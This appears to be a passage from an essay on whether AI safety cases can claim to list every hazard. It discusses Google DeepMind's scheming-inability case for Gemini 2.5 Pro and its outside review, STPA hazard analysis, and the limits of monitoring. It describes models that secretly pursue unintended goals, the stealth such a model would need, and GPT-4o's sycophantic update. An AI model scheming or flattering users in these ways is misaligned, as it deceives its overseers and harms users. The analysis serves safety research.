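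A claim that the list names every hazard would have been true of this tsunami and of the Nimrod fire. The claim also has to cover the full range of each hazard, and somebody has to finish analysing the hazards on the list. An AI developer could make TEPCO's mistake by listing cyberattacks but assuming that attackers will have only a few days and modest skill.

### How many hazards do analysts miss?

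Nobody has a reliable general figure for the share of hazards that the standard methods miss. Measuring it directly would require a complete list of hazards to compare against.

One substitute is to look back at accidents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers spent five months working part-time on the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Ordinary engineering had therefore missed important problems, even at a company with plenty of expertise. But the pilot doesn't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many defects the two engineers missed themselves.

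Another substitute comes from ecology, where biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate the number of faults in code. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. If the teams work independently and every hazard is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12, or 25. Together the teams have found 23, so about two are missing. But if some hazards are hard for everyone to see, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low.

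The missing rate matters because it determines how much a search that finds nothing should raise confidence in the list. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that its list lacks a serious hazard. It hires outsiders who would find such a hazard 60 percent of the time, and they find nothing. The chance that the list is complete rises from 50 to 71 percent. If the outsiders share the company's blind spots and would find a missing hazard 10 percent of the time, the chance rises to only 53 percent.

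### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm in this way:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth, at the level of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its surroundings.
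2. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these.
3. The model therefore could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

Premise 1 takes the place of a completeness claim. It implies that a model could not cause severe harm without both abilities, so the developer can test for those two abilities instead of listing every possible disaster.

Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on this case for three months, or four person-months in all. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) applied Assurance 2.0, which one of them had co-invented. They praised the case for its clear top claim, which avoided the harder task of proving that the model was aligned. They also praised Phuong and colleagues for designing thoughtful tests and making them public, for being unusually open about their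 reasoning, and for listing several defeaters themselves.

### What the list of risks left out

Google DeepMind's framework at the time assessed three categories of risk: misuse by people, automated machine-learning research, and misalignment. The reviewers objected that these didn't cover a person and a misaligned model doing harm together, mistakes by a model with no bad intent, or harms that emerge when many people, organisations and AI systems interact. They couldn't tell whether the safety case was meant to cover the first two of these omissions. Its top claim, read literally, ruled out severe harm by any route, but the text was mostly about scheming.

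Google DeepMind knew about these gaps. Its broader safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and states that the four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Shah and colleagues expect that combining the defences for misuse and misalignment will usually help when the two occur together. They set aside mistakes because ordinary precautions such as testing and gradual release have made severe harm from *human* mistakes extremely unlikely, and structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't create.

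Those are sensible reasons for dividing up the work, but they don't support the belief that a model is safe from mistakes. A case with the broad top claim would still need an argument about mistakes.

The hazard analysis by Phuong and colleagues described three ways a scheming model might do harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and distorting decisions. The reviewers found the list a useful start, but saw no recognised method behind it and no argument that it was complete. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and an analyst can't list what might go wrong without knowing where the model will be used.

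### Does severe harm require stealth?

Google DeepMind supports the stealth premise with an analogy to employees. Oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers looked for cases where ordinary oversight had failed to stop great damage, and chose two.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Losses in the United Kingdom alone were estimated at $2 billion or more. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone made a bad change to an important system and the usual checks failed, even though nobody had tried to hide anything.

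These examples count against a claim that harm *could not* happen, since one counterexample refutes it. They are weaker evidence against a claim that harm is unlikely, because companies install many updates and two well-known accidents don't show how often a harmful change gets past review. Google DeepMind could instead claim that severe harm without stealth is very unlikely, but it would then need to estimate how unlikely.

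Whether the accidents count depends on the meaning of "severe". Shah and colleagues define severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They say human extinction qualifies and a single self-driving car crash doesn't. They consider decisions about cases in between the "purview of society", guided by how much risk people will tolerate.

The reviewers replied that without an agreed definition, Google DeepMind has to state what scale of harm its case covers. Their own threshold was losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. Of the two counterexamples, CrowdStrike and Knight Capital, only CrowdStrike meets that threshold. Under Google DeepMind's looser wording, a defender could dismiss both.

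Google DeepMind has a fair point that a company shouldn't decide alone how much danger the public must accept. But a company could state a provisional figure without taking that decision away from anyone, and the public could then see what the company had assumed.

### How much weight the review deserves

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a decision to deploy a model, but they couldn't establish whether Google DeepMind had used it to make such a decision. The company cited it in the document accompanying Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it may have been exploratory research. If so, the lack of a full record of hazards is much easier to excuse. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

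They also had limited contact with the company. Phuong clarified the top claim before they started, and Google DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. The company doesn't appear to have published a reply, so the best defence of the stealth premise may not yet be public.

The reviewers found many of their main doubts in about the first week of reading, before any structured analysis, and those with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted them more easily. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit from a short review by experienced people. The longer analysis helped the reviewers develop their doubts and test the evidence. They concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top-level stealth on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack it in real use.

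### Independent hazard analysis

Mylius reports that AI companies describe workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as their ways of finding hazards, but no systematic method. One such method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed:

1. Analysts name the losses that people want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. They map who or what controls each part of the system, and what information each controller receives.
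3. For every control action, they ask what happens if the controller doesn't take it, takes it when it is harmful, takes it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
4. They work out why each of these might happen.

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows how this could help. One control action is withdrawing a bad update. In step 3, an analyst asks what would happen if the company withdrew it too late, and in step 4, what might cause the delay. A plausible answer is that the company relies on users' ratings and that users might like an update that harms them. The analyst could reach that answer without first thinking of sycophancy.

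This is hindsight, and the method still depends on step 1. If nobody names harm to users' mental health as a loss, the later steps may never lead to it. Mylius found causes of failure that an earlier sketch of a safety case hadn't covered, but that sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. A fair test would give the same system to several teams using different methods.

Borrowing another field's list of hazards takes less work. In Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a team led by the same person as the outside review played the staff of a fictional robotics firm that wanted an AI to write code. When they compared their safety case with a British security agency's report on the risks that employees pose, they found they had overlooked the possibility that the AI might influence staff or help someone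 with bad intentions. They ran out of time to pursue these omissions but had found them before any deployment.

Both approaches can reduce the number of unknown hazards. Based on the arithmetic on blind spots, they probably work best when the second search starts from different assumptions.

### Narrower claims and expiry dates

The robotics team had hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case. They found defeaters they couldn't resolve, so they narrowed the proposal from general use across the firm to a coding assistant for one department. Later they narrowed the decision from whether to deploy the assistant to whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence.

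Restricting how a system is used removes hazards, because a model with no access to the payroll can't corrupt it. If Google DeepMind instead narrowed its claim from "could not cause severe harm" to "could not cause severe harm by scheming", the claim would be more accurate, but the model's hazards would be the same. The change is worth making, but it only discloses that the safety case leaves out other causes of harm.

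An expiry condition limits how long a developer can rely on an old list of hazards as the system changes. Phuong and colleagues expected their conclusion to hold for immediate successors of the model within four months. The outside reviewers also wanted measurable triggers, such as a new version, a jump in test scores or use in a new setting. They were concerned because planning and situational awareness make a model more useful, so the developer was working to improve some of the same abilities whose absence made the model safe. An expiry date can help uncover missing hazards only if it prompts the developer to search for new ones rather than just rerun the old tests.

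### Monitoring and stated doubt

Incident monitoring can reveal hazards that a company's tests left out, as it did with the GPT-4o update. But it reveals them only after release, and withdrawing a model can't undo a harm such as a pandemic.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues examine a hypothetical safety case that relies on monitoring to handle new kinds of cyberattack. The developer promises to detect any new kind and take the model offline within seven days. One supporting claim is that monitoring detects *all* new kinds of attack within a day, which is another completeness claim. They point out that a developer can't be confident of noticing something whose nature it doesn't know, and suggest putting more emphasis on a system's ability to withstand and recover from surprises.

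They also asked 50 simulated experts, all run on one small OpenAI model, to estimate how likely various defeaters in a related case were to hold. The average estimate was 71 percent for cyber risks outpacing monitoring and 69 percent for serious attacks staying undisclosed. Repeated runs gave similar numbers, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because 50 copies of one model can make the same mistake.

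The last remedy is to state the doubt that remains. In British safety regulation, as Feakins and colleagues explain, someone takes responsibility for the remaining risk and must reduce it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That person can weigh the probability of a known hazard against its severity, but has no figure for either when the hazard isn't on the list. Writing "we may have missed something" is honest and may persuade a cautious executive to wait, but it doesn't add the missing hazards to the list.

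The same applies to writing down a completeness claim. This exposes the assumption to attack, and any reduction in omissions comes from the attack.

### The critics

Leveson has argued since at least 2011 that asking people to prove a system safe encourages them to collect support for what they already believe. She thinks safety engineers should try to show that the system is *unsafe*. The history of the Nimrod strongly supports this view, and the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case adopted the same attitude.

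Barrett, Fox and colleagues answer that a biased author is tolerable if an equally determined opponent checks the work, as with defence and prosecution lawyers in court. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. The court comparison assumes that both sides have access to the evidence. But Google DeepMind's reviewers had four person-months and public documents, while the company had the model, the logs and the staff who built it.

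Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them short, to discourage companies from producing paperwork that merely confirms what everyone assumes. In a December 2009 statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. But Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry rejected risk cases.

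Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that AI companies will produce safety cases that justify high confidence, and would rather they focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does gather evidence, from the first design decisions until the system's retirement. They complain that AI developers tend to write one at the end, when the argument amounts to having tested the model and found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, with testing as only one step.

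This is good advice for reducing omissions, since a hazard is easier to remove before anyone has built it in. But it doesn't settle which hazards belong in the analysis. In a basic example, Feakins and colleagues start from the claim that an AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact" and support it by examining two dangers, weapons of mass destruction and a model that only pretends to be aligned. They don't claim that examining those two is enough.
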